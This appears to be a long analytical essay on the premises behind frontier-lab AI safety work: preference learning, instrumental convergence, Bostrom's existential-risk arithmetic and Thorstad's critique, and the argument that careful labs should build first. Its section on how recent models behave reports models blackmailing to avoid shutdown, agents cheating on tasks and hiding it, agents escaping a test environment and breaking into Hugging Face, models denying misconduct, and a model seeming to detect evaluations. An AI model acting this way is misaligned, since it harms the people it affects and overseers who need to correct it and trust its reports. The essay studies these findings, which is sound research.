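In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Legg and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a method for teaching an AI system a goal that nobody had written down. They wanted a simulated figure to do a backflip, which is hard to define in code. A person compared about 900 pairs of short clips and chose the better one in each. The system learned to predict these choices and used its predictions as the reward. Harding and Kirk-Giannini explain that this kind of training is useful because people often find it easier to judge an answer than to write one. OpenAI later used the same approach to turn language models into assistants.

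The labs' work has since moved further from the original. *Alignment*, the home page of Anthropic's alignment team, describes research into the ideal "assistant" persona for Claude, alongside testing and oversight. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, have also narrowed their aims. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and Smith) announced that a Google DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar turn at Anthropic.

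Later work dropped much of Yudkowsky's programme. The 2016 paper did not address how an AI could keep its goals while rewriting itself. Researchers moved from hoping to prove a design safe before building it to testing models after training. Because models now learn their goals, nobody can find those goals by reading the code. Some researchers think these losses will matter. *Returning to ARC*, an essay about Christiano's Alignment Research Center, argues that even optimists about monitoring and control expect both to fail eventually, when people can no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if someone points it out.

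Researchers in the field dropped the founders' methods within about a decade and replaced them with tools from mainstream machine learning, but the founders' worries lasted longer. A founder effect alone can't explain this, because it would have left researchers still working on decision theory. Prestige bias predicts the difference, since people defer more to respected figures on claims they can't test, and researchers could test preference training but not claims about a superintelligence.

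The founders may still have influenced which worries counted as safety. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers on AI safety and AI ethics and found that 83% of collaborations were within a single field. Commerce also played a part, since preference training, unlike decision theory, made models easier to sell.

### How recent models behave

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail a fictional engineer to avoid being shut down. One example in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) follows Omohundro's reasoning almost step by step. The model had the goal of serving American interests, and it reasoned that it could not do so if it were shut down, so it should threaten to reveal an affair. This is good evidence for instrumental convergence in a current model. But the testers had supplied the goal, so it does not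 show a model pursuing a final goal that nobody intended.

The model may also have been imitating AIs described in its training text. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the main cause was a gap in Claude's safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of chat. When the model could act on its own, it fell back on what it had learned about how AIs behave from its original training text, probably including science fiction. In one test it misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If the model had been pursuing a settled goal of its own, the name should have made no difference. The training text may even have included arguments like Omohundro's, in which case the model could have been repeating his prediction rather than confirming it.

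Kutasov and colleagues then tried several ways to fix the problem in an older model, Claude Sonnet 4:

- They trained it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations. Misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%.
- They used examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons, and the rate fell to about 3%.
- They trained it on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. This did as well as their largest set of temptation examples, with about a twenty-eighth of the text.

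The improvement carried over to a test that looks nothing like the advice conversations. After this training, the model reasoned that its shutdown was a legitimate company decision and complied, though it still had the same goal. In Omohundro's terms, training had counteracted the drive.

Other results are less encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained directly on test-like scenarios, almost stopped blackmailing but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than later models. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The evidence on training with stories and documents is mixed. Kutasov and colleagues cut blackmail from 65% to 19% by training a model on fiction about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's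 constitution, and in a related experiment the benefits of the documents survived later training. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that the effects of documents about misaligned AIs tended to vanish after later training and did not carry over to more realistic tests. The two companies used different models and documents, so both findings could be right.

The size of the problem varies enormously between models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, one agent had the job of freeing space in a shared store. It deleted a large file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. The results run from 0.8% of runs to 62.8%:

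| Model | Company | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The figures for Claude and Grok come from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

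The seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which make some of the most capable systems. If cheating were a natural result of capability, the strongest models should cheat most. Differences in training are the most likely explanation, though weaker models may also cheat more because they can't do the task honestly. Even at the lowest rate, 0.8% of runs, an agent has a 55% chance of cheating at least once in 100 runs (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), assuming the tasks are as tempting as Gray Swan's.

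*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) relays the claim in its title. The claim would follow if each model had one underlying disposition, but Vaid's agents and the tests with different names suggest that a model's behavior depends heavily on the situation. How often a model cheats on small tasks, whether rarely or frequently, is therefore an uncertain guide to what it will do when more is at stake.

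A low rate may also mean that a model has recognised the test. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% on Anthropic's tests for misalignment, apparently because it could tell that they were tests. Bostrom's treacherous turn predicts that a dangerous AI will behave well while it is still weak, so his argument is compatible with both 0.8% and 62.8%, which makes it hard to refute by watching what models do. Bad behaviour in tests also confirms the argument less than it seems to, because an AI that was scheming patiently would have passed.

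Some misconduct has happened outside simulations. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Omohundro had predicted in 2008 that capable systems would treat barriers as problems to solve and would break into other machines. The agents' conduct in this case matched his prediction, and the ordinary goal of passing a test was enough to produce it.

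AI models are also often dishonest about their misconduct. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute caught all five models it tested cheating on hacking tasks, and that most would not admit it. The denials could be strategic deception, or they could come from a more mundane learned habit of playing down problems, which Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* tentatively suggests as the cause of similar behaviour.

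User complaints suggest the same thing. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents. An AI classifier labeled 43% of them as overeagerness and 0.7% as self-modification. Nobody has verified the reports, and users are more likely to notice an agent that does too much than one that is quietly altering itself.

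These results strongly support a weaker claim than the classic argument, namely that training instills the intended conduct imperfectly and that the gaps appear in situations the training did not cover. They also give some support to instrumental convergence, at least within a single task. There is little sign so far of the lasting, unintended final goals that the classic argument also depends on, though such goals could still appear in more capable systems. The weaker claim is worrying in itself, because agents that break into companies do damage whether or not they have such goals.

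### Why the labs accepted the argument

People at the labs partly borrowed the reasons they gave at the time. Omohundro and Bostrom had already raised the concern about resources in Altman's *Machine intelligence, part 1*, and had already argued, as he did, that survival would be a useful subgoal for many programs. But Altman also expected that someone would eventually give a program the explicit goal of surviving and reproducing, and that scenario does not depend on instrumental convergence. "Concrete Problems" is stronger evidence of independent thought, because its argument works even for readers who think superintelligence is a fantasy.

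Bostrom and Yudkowsky were less independent of each other than readers who trusted both may have thought. Goertzel found that nearly all the core ideas in Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had appeared in Yudkowsky's thinking earlier or at about the same time, though he concedes that Bostrom added many details. An executive who hesitated to cite Yudkowsky, a self-taught blogger, could cite Bostrom, an Oxford professor, for much the same view.

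The field's response to objections like Goertzel's counts against the idea that researchers simply deferred to the founding thinkers. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, people who argue that advanced AI is dangerous now typically point to trained systems that had the wrong reward or learned the wrong goal. Goertzel had asked for examples like these, about the AIs people build, although nothing suggests that researchers changed their case because of him. Anthropic's confidence in the assumption also seems to have changed along with the argument. The company said in 2023 that making AI safe might turn out to be fairly easy, and Kutasov and colleagues traced blackmail to a gap in training that Anthropic could fill.

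The labs kept Yudkowsky's worry about unintended goals, but they did not accept his estimate of how hard the problem is or follow him when he became almost certain of disaster. Accepting that estimate would have meant giving up their main business.

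## The assumption that preventing human extinction comes first

An AI with unintended goals could do many kinds of damage, from deleting a colleague's files to killing everyone. Bostrom argued that preventing human extinction should come before almost every other good cause. His reasoning depends on how many people could live in the future, but someone can worry about extinction without accepting his argument.

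### Bostrom's arithmetic

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) started with the potential lives lost by delaying space settlement. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has about 10^13 stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, humanity loses the chance of more than 10^13 lives for every second of delay.

Bostrom concluded from this that safety matters far more than speed, although the argument seems to favor developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, so arriving 10 million years late would waste at most about 1% of the time available, while extinction would waste all of it. Cutting the risk by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He wrote that reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who want the largest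 possible total of well-being.

In 2013 he gave a version that doesn't need space travel. If a billion people live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years, and each lives for a century, there will be 10^16 future lives. One millionth of a percentage point is a probability of 10^−8, so cutting the risk of extinction by that much saves, on average:

10^16 × 10^−8 = 10^8 lives

By this reckoning, a change too small for anyone to detect is worth as much as saving 100 million people. The argument has four premises:

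1. Future lives count as much as present ones, including the lives of people who will never exist if humanity dies out.
2. The future will be very large if humanity survives the present danger.
3. People can change the risk by acting now.
4. The right guide to action is expected value, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability.

Many people reject the first premise because they think nobody is harmed by never being born. Economists also often give future benefits less weight than present ones. With a discount rate of 1% a year and a constant population, the whole future counts for only about as much as one undiscounted century. The fourth premise implies that people should choose an undetectable reduction in extinction risk over saving 99 million lives for certain.

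### Thorstad's objection

David Thorstad, who also criticised the intelligence explosion argument, accepts the first and last premises for the sake of argument and attacks the second. In *High risk, low reward*, he points out that surviving this century doesn't guarantee surviving the next one. Suppose every century has the same value, v, and the same extinction risk, r:

- For people who get through this century, its value and the expected value of all later centuries add up to v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + …, which equals v/r.
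- Removing a fraction f of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through it by f × r.
- The gain is therefore f × r × v/r = f × v.

Halving this century's risk adds the same value whether the risk is high or low. If v is the value of one century, halving a 20% risk adds ten percentage points to the chance of reaching a future worth 5v, and halving a 2% risk adds one point to the chance of reaching a future worth 50v. Either way, the gain is 0.5v. Even removing all of this century's risk gains only v.

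Bostrom's figure becomes much smaller if the risk of extinction stays high. If each century contains 10 billion lives and always carries a 20% risk, avoiding extinction now saves about 50 billion future lives on average, not 10^16. Cutting the current risk by a millionth of a percentage point then saves about 500 lives on average instead of 100 million.

People who give priority to preventing extinction often think the risk is high. Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. In Thorstad's model, however, a higher risk makes prevention less valuable, because reducing the risk by one percentage point gains ten times as much when the risk is 2% a century as when it is 20%. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), an economics paper, similarly concludes that a society that expects to die out has less reason to invest in its future, including its own survival.

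More generous assumptions help only a little. If a project cut a 20% risk by a tenth in this century and every later one, it would gain five-ninths of v. If each century's value grew with the square of its distance from now, cutting this century's risk alone by a tenth would gain 4.5v.

### Is this an unusually dangerous period?

The large numbers come back if the danger is temporary. Carl Sagan, the astronomer, described a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but has not yet learned to control that power. If humanity gets through it, the risk might fall and stay low. Thorstad calculated the value of removing a tenth of this century's risk if the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period:

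| Length of dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 centuries | 1.6v | 16v | 160v |
| 10 centuries | 0.4v | 2.8v | 26.9v |
| 20 centuries | 0.1v | 0.4v | 3.0v |
| 50 centuries | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |

He compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts a weekend, it makes sense to spend almost everything on surviving. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

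Bostrom's result requires the later risk to be even lower than in the table. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the risk then drops to one in a million per century, a risk reduction of a millionth of a percentage point is worth about 80 million lives, close to his 100 million. The dispute is therefore mostly about whether to expect such a drop.

Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, acquiring virtues such as patience and unity. Thorstad replies that nobody has shown how this would reduce the risk enough. A united world would have twenty times as much at stake as a country with 5% of the world's people, but less than seven times as much as China or India, which each have more than 15%. He doubts that these larger stakes would cut the risk many thousandfold.

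Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked at OpenAI, argued in 2020 that people should spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have more to lose. A commenter on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, an earlier version of Thorstad's paper, had the same intuition but expected people to stop buying more safety once it cost more than it was worth. Thorstad calls Aschenbrenner's argument one of the best available, but objects that new technology, not consumption, causes most of the risks that pessimists fear, and that each country would rather let others pay for safety. He adds that safety technology can also be dangerous, since a machine that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also be used to push one towards it.

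Bostrom's circle has another reason to expect the risk to drop. A well-aligned superintelligence might manage all the other dangers, so the perilous period could end within decades. Thorstad mentions this argument in a footnote but leaves it aside for lack of space. That is a serious gap, because people who expect superintelligence soon are the most likely to use it. But the argument makes the case for preventing extinction depend on the other assumptions about AI. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly notes that many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of the century, so doubts about the danger from AI also weaken the case for longtermism.

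Some defenders reply that the drop in risk only has to be possible. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that people should give some weight to an immense future, perhaps one that advanced technology creates quickly before humanity dies out. If there is a 1% chance that the risk will fall to one in a million after two centuries, the undetectable change is still worth about 800,000 lives. This is a good answer to anyone who treats a constant risk as certain, but it relies more heavily on the premise that people should follow expected value even when nearly all of the value comes from an unlikely outcome.

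### The case from people alive today

A much simpler reason to prevent extinction is that it would kill everyone now alive. A 10% chance of extinction means 800 million deaths on average. A project that cut the risk by a tenth of a percentage point would save 8 million lives on average, not counting people not yet born.

Almost any ethical view treats a risk of this size as important. But the case for working on it depends on the risk being sizeable and on someone being able to reduce it noticeably. Cutting it by a millionth of a percentage point saves only 80 lives in expectation. In 2003 Bostrom wrote that if only existing people matter and none of them will live to see space settled, extinction is a disaster of roughly the same order as world poverty or disease, and preventing it should be "a very important but not completely dominating concern".

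The two arguments also treat near-extinction differently. Derek Parfit compared a war that kills 99% of people with one that kills everyone. Counting only the people alive at the time, the second war is about 1% worse. Parfit thought it many times worse because it also prevents all future lives.

They can even give opposite advice about how fast to build AI. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only existing people, who have about 40 years left to live on average. He assumes that superintelligence would either kill everyone at once or cure ageing and raise life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If x is the chance of death, launching it immediately gives people longer lives on average when:

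(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. When Bostrom allows for safety research that reduces the danger over time, waiting often becomes worthwhile, but usually for only a few years. In 2003 he found that reducing the risk by a single percentage point was worth millions of years of delay.

The 97% figure depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 33%. The calculation also treats a gamble with everyone's life like a patient's choice to have surgery, although a patient can refuse. Someone who thinks it is wrong to risk people's lives without their consent could reject the gamble even if it would lengthen lives on average.

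Economists have studied views between these two. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a planner who cares about the future but gives later years less weight. Even a tiny long-run risk of extinction can justify giving up a substantial share of consumption, especially if the planner discounts the future only slightly and AI makes the economy grow fast. This result doesn't require Bostrom's largest numbers, but it still depends partly on caring about a rich and distant future.

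### Which argument the labs rely on

The interests of people alive today are enough to justify most of what the labs' public documents say. OpenAI's mission is for AGI to benefit all of humanity, which doesn't require counting people not yet born. Anthropic's legal purpose includes the words "long term", which are ambiguous. They also appear in the name of its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members choose some of the company's directors and have no financial stake in the company. The name could refer to future generations, or it could mean only that investors shouldn't put next year's profits first.

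OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers "severe harm", which means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Eight thousand deaths would be a millionth of the world's population. In May, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a way to mitigate "catastrophic risks", a term that also covers disasters far smaller than extinction.

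A lab that followed Bostrom's 2013 arithmetic would treat a tiny chance of extinction as far worse than the near-certain death of thousands. A threshold in the thousands doesn't distinguish between the two. People who believe the arithmetic could still find such a threshold useful, because a model able to kill thousands may be an early warning of one able to kill everyone. Legal requirements also influence these documents. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets Californian and European rules, again defines the risks it covers partly by severe harm.

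Leaders of all three labs have publicly called preventing human extinction a priority, though not the only one. In May 2023 Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". That wording is closer to the argument based on the interests of people alive today than to Bostrom's view that reducing existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four".

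The movement around the labs has used both arguments. *The case for reducing existential risks*, published by 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective altruism, says that "our first priority should be to survive", since a civilisation that survives can solve its other problems later. This argument appeals to the future but doesn't depend on exactly how large that future will be.

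### Who disputes the priority

Some of the dissent comes from longtermists themselves. Bostrom's rule of thumb, which he called maxipok, is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), whose co-author William MacAskill helped to found effective altruism, argues that improving the future can matter as much as making sure there is one. It imagines that a world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero but make the future 5% worse through authoritarian control. If a good future is worth 100, the choice is:

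- without the world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
- with it: 1 × 95 = 95

Following maxipok means choosing the world government, even though its expected value is lower. Bostrom offered the principle only as a rule of thumb, which is one reply to *Against Maxipok*. That answers the charge that he was inconsistent, but people who use the rule still need to know when it fails.

Researchers who study present harms raise a different objection. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) wrote *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* for AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates how automated systems affect people. They accept that long-term risks are real, but object to multiplying a guessed probability by an almost unlimited number of future people, because the result will outweigh any violation of the rights of people alive now. They also think such calculations favour dangers that are easy to model.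 For example, few longtermists study how violations of rights could weaken democracy and leave countries unable to cooperate against a later catastrophe.

These criticisms are strong against Bostrom's arithmetic, where the size of the future can outweigh everything else. They are weaker against the case based on people alive today, because a right to life gives people reason to object to a 10% chance of being killed. Loi and colleagues are right that this probability would be a judgement, not a measured frequency. But governments can't avoid such judgements, since ignoring a danger also means assuming something about how likely it is. The claim that democratic decline is a comparably plausible route to collapse is also uncertain, and Loi and colleagues say it needs more research.

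Work on AI safety doesn't have to begin with extinction. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two databases and followed citations from 11 influential papers. They selected 383 of the 2,783 papers they found and sorted them into eight types of risk. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, such as a classifier that fails when its data contain errors. Others dealt with attacks on models, poor monitoring, or robots that try dangerous actions while learning. Only some papers in the smallest group, on undesirable behaviour, discussed existential risk directly. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh argue that treating extinction as the field's defining concern may drive away people who work on safety for other reasons, and may lead people who doubt that danger to oppose safety measures in general.

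The review's method makes the field look broader than it might to someone at a lab. The search terms included "robust", which brings in a lot of ordinary engineering, and the review largely left out preprints and forums such as LessWrong, where much of the discussion of extinction takes place. The search also ended in November 2023. The review is good evidence that researchers can work on safety for reasons other than preventing extinction, but little evidence of what motivates people at Anthropic or OpenAI.

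### Signs of deference

The reasons lab leaders have given in public do not suggest that they adopted Bostrom's arithmetic. For example, one can accept Altman's 2015 warning about superhuman AI without counting unborn people. Bostrom's prestige may still have helped make extinction a respectable subject. Ough reports that Musk and Bill Gates publicly praised *Superintelligence* and that Bostrom briefed a United Nations committee in October 2015. Anyone who took the danger more seriously because of those endorsements was deferring to others about how likely extinction was, even if they could see for themselves that it would be bad.

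The response to Thorstad is harder to interpret. In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms*, Mathers (2025) asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether any leading longtermist had properly answered Thorstad. One commenter, Trammell, said that others had refuted every important argument of Thorstad's before Thorstad made it. Trammell's main example was asteroid monitoring, and another commenter objected that this doesn't defend the AI work longtermists favour. Ryan Greenblatt pointed to an earlier reply by the researcher Carl Shulman, who expects the risk to fall. Some people in the movement had therefore considered the objection and had an answer, but the thread doesn't show how many others had read either side.

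Mathers also suggested that AI safety might be worth the money just for saving people alive now. If funders moved to that argument after losing confidence in Bostrom's, they might be looking for another reason to keep the same conclusion. But the argument is not new, since Bostrom discussed existing people in 2003.

Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, offers a rare chance to see whether his followers change their views when he does. The test is imperfect because he gave reasons that might persuade readers whoever wrote them, and because he had not fully changed his mind. In the discussion of the paper, he wrote that he would not endorse counting only existing people, all things considered. Some admirers refused to follow him. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds things to admire in Bostrom but calls the push to speed up AI "abhorrent"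 in present circumstances. The labs were already building AI quickly before the paper appeared, so their pace can't be a response to it.

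## The assumption that careful people should build it first

Someone who thinks AI might kill everyone has an obvious reason not to build it. Yet Legg called AI his number one risk for the century a year after he co-founded DeepMind, and Altman was publishing warnings about superhuman AI in the year he helped launch OpenAI. Four premises reconcile the fear with the work:

1. Someone will build powerful AI whatever any one group does.
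2. The leading builders will shape how it turns out.
3. A careful group does more good at the front than it could do outside.
4. Its entry won't speed up the race enough to cancel that gain.

If all four are true, careful people should build powerful AI, preferably before anyone else does.

### The argument in the labs' own words

In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman considered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not". Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor he then ran, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. He did not explain why Google would be worse, or consider whether a rival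 project would make Google hurry.

One reason Musk distrusted Google was DeepMind, which Google had bought in 2014. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". He thought its chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He also wrote that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. A lab that follows this rule will move faster than the evidence about its rivals justifies. If the rivals follow it too, they will all speed up in response to one another.

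OpenAI stated the second and third premises outright in its 2018 charter. It wrote that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to deal with AGI's effects on society, because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also addressed the fourth premise by promising to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project with compatible values that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

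Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) admits that the company is developing what it considers potentially one of the most dangerous technologies in history. It calls this "a calculated bet" and makes the bet conditional on powerful AI "coming regardless". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) explains how he expects the bet to succeed. Anthropic would build carefully, publish safety methods that others could adopt, and show that caution can be good for business. He calls this a "Race to the Top" and denies that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He adds that it works best from the lead but still works to some extent from behind, so his version of the argument doesn't strictly require Anthropic to be first.

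### Whether anyone could stop it

Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable." He thinks technologies develop where the money is, and that regulation helps determine where the money goes.

Altman's email gives some support to this objection, because he thought he could recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers in the field. If so few people mattered that much, persuading them not to build AGI might have delayed it, although others could eventually have learned to do their work. People worried about AI put little effort into public persuasion at the time, so nobody found out how much it could have achieved.

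But the first premise is only about what one group can do alone. In 2015 Google was already spending heavily on AI, and it would hardly have stopped because Altman stayed out. The premise would no longer be a reason to build AI only if several companies or governments could agree to stop together. Altman didn't address this possibility in his email, apart from promising to support regulation.

History gives some reason for pessimism about such agreements. In 1946 the United States offered to place atomic weapons under international control, but the plan failed within a year. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) blames a race that neither side would leave first. He uses this example to urge a different choice this time, but it also shows how hard that choice is.

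### How much the leaders control

A small lead matters most if AI improves explosively. A three-month lead could then let one lab reach superintelligence alone, and its choices could decide everything. If progress is gradual, a rival reaches the same level three months later and makes its own choices. The second premise therefore relies on the assumption of an intelligence explosion.

A careless lab a few months behind could still cause the catastrophe that the careful leader avoided. In his November essay, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

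Amodei answers that a leader can change what its rivals do. Many people have joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". He also points out that after Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, a White House accord recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

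These are one chief executive's observations about a strategy he designed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the recruitment effect but worries that applicants may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it, which would mislead other companies about what recruits value. The wide gaps between companies' models in Gray Swan's cheating tests suggest that good practice spreads unevenly. Builders strongly influence their own models, but the most careful ones haven't brought everyone else up to their level.

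### Safety research at the front

In 2011 an interviewer asked Legg whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably safe before trying to build AGI. Legg called this "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was, how to measure it or how a human-level AI would work, so they could hardly say how to make one safe. He thought they could settle some theoretical questions in advance, but he expected abstract analysis to be "very shaky" without "a concrete and grounded understanding of AGI".

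One reader objected that understanding AGI is different from building it. Researchers could study a range of possible designs, verify that all of them were safe, and only then start experimenting within that range. That was a reasonable hope in 2011, but evidence from the next decade supported Legg. MIRI's theorems had found little practical use by 2015, whereas training from human preferences, which did prove useful, came from experiments on working systems.

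Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the same answer in more detail. The company had four reasons for studying the largest models:

- Some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human level.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to see how models' safety properties change as the models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of this will probably have to come from large models.

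OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* similarly says that the company's best safety work came from working with its most capable models.

These are good reasons for having access to the strongest models, but much weaker reasons for selling them. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and at first used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It started deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A company can study a frontier model without selling it, though it may then struggle to pay for the next one.

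Outsiders can also study frontier models without building them, as METR's staff did at Anthropic. But they need the company's permission, and Anthropic redacted much of what METR's staff found most informative. Karpf doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. He expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic if they earn a fifth of what the employees at the next desk earn. At least one person, Joe Benton, has gone the other way, leaving Anthropic's safety team for METR in 2026.

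Benton's reason for leaving Anthropic is a problem for the third premise. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety, because falling behind would hurt it too much. If he is right, a group that was careful when it entered the race will become less careful the longer it stays. Anthropic's record is mixed. It has accepted some costly delays, but Benton thinks it avoided an incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face partly through luck.

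### What another competitor costs

OpenAI's first days show how a new company can intensify a race. On 11 December 2015, the day of the launch, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind was about to make "massive counteroffers" to everyone at OpenAI. The next day OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked its members to promise to ignore all other offers. Musk had already insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding because he thought $100 million would look hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending.

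Bidding for researchers attracts people and money to the field, though higher pay doesn't by itself produce faster discoveries, and much of the bidding may only have moved researchers between employers. Amodei concedes more generally that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz argues more harshly that Anthropic is racing to superintelligence in order to lead the race on safety, and so draws others into both races. He thinks even the best safety practices are still far from good enough.

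A simple calculation shows what the fourth premise requires. Suppose a careless leader would cause a catastrophe with a probability of 20% and a careful leader with a probability of 10%. If a careful group enters, it has a 30% chance of taking the lead from the careless one. The risk falls from 20% to:

0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%

Entry is worthwhile if nothing else changes. But if the extra competition leaves less time for safety work and adds three percentage points to either leader's risk, the total returns to 20%, which cancels the gain. If the careful group's example also lowers the careless leader's risk by two points, the total is 18.6%, and entry is worthwhile again. Nobody has measured any of these quantities for a real lab.

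The gain also depends on whether the group is as careful as it thinks. If its true risk is 15% instead of 10%, entering reduces the overall risk by only 1.5 percentage points, before counting any downsides. DeepMind's founders took the danger of AI seriously, but OpenAI's founders still saw DeepMind as the danger. Anthropic's founders later came to distrust OpenAI. At least two of these groups believed they were more careful than the company they were competing with, and the field has grown from one large competitor to three.

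Bostrom, Sandberg and the philosopher Thomas Douglas described a general form of this problem in 2016 and called it the unilateralist's curse. When any one of several groups can act alone, the group most likely to act is the one that most overestimates the benefits. Suppose five groups are equally careful, but each has an independent 20% chance of wrongly believing that it is much more careful than the rest. The chance that at least one enters the race because of this mistake is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

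### A plan that outlived its early advocate

Yudkowsky had a plan like this long before the labs did. His institute originally set out to build a superintelligence itself, but dropped the idea well before 2013. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that developers can't reliably choose the goals a modern AI acquires in training, so a superintelligence made this way would kill everyone, however careful its makers were. They want governments to agree on a worldwide halt.

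In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares reject the third premise more than the first. If careful builders would fail too, it hardly matters who builds first. They also think governments could stop the race together, though no single company can.

The labs kept building, which counts against the idea that they deferred to Yudkowsky on this question. Altman had discussed the risks with Soares, and Anthropic's founders almost certainly knew Yudkowsky's views. OpenAI and Anthropic also weren't following an old plan of his, since both companies started after his institute had dropped it.

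The evidence is weaker than it looks, though. Yudkowsky gave reasons for changing his mind, and people who didn't change theirs may have considered those reasons and found them unconvincing. They may also have been deferring to someone else. A new employee at Anthropic is more likely to look to Amodei than to Yudkowsky on whether to build AI, and Amodei hasn't dropped the plan.

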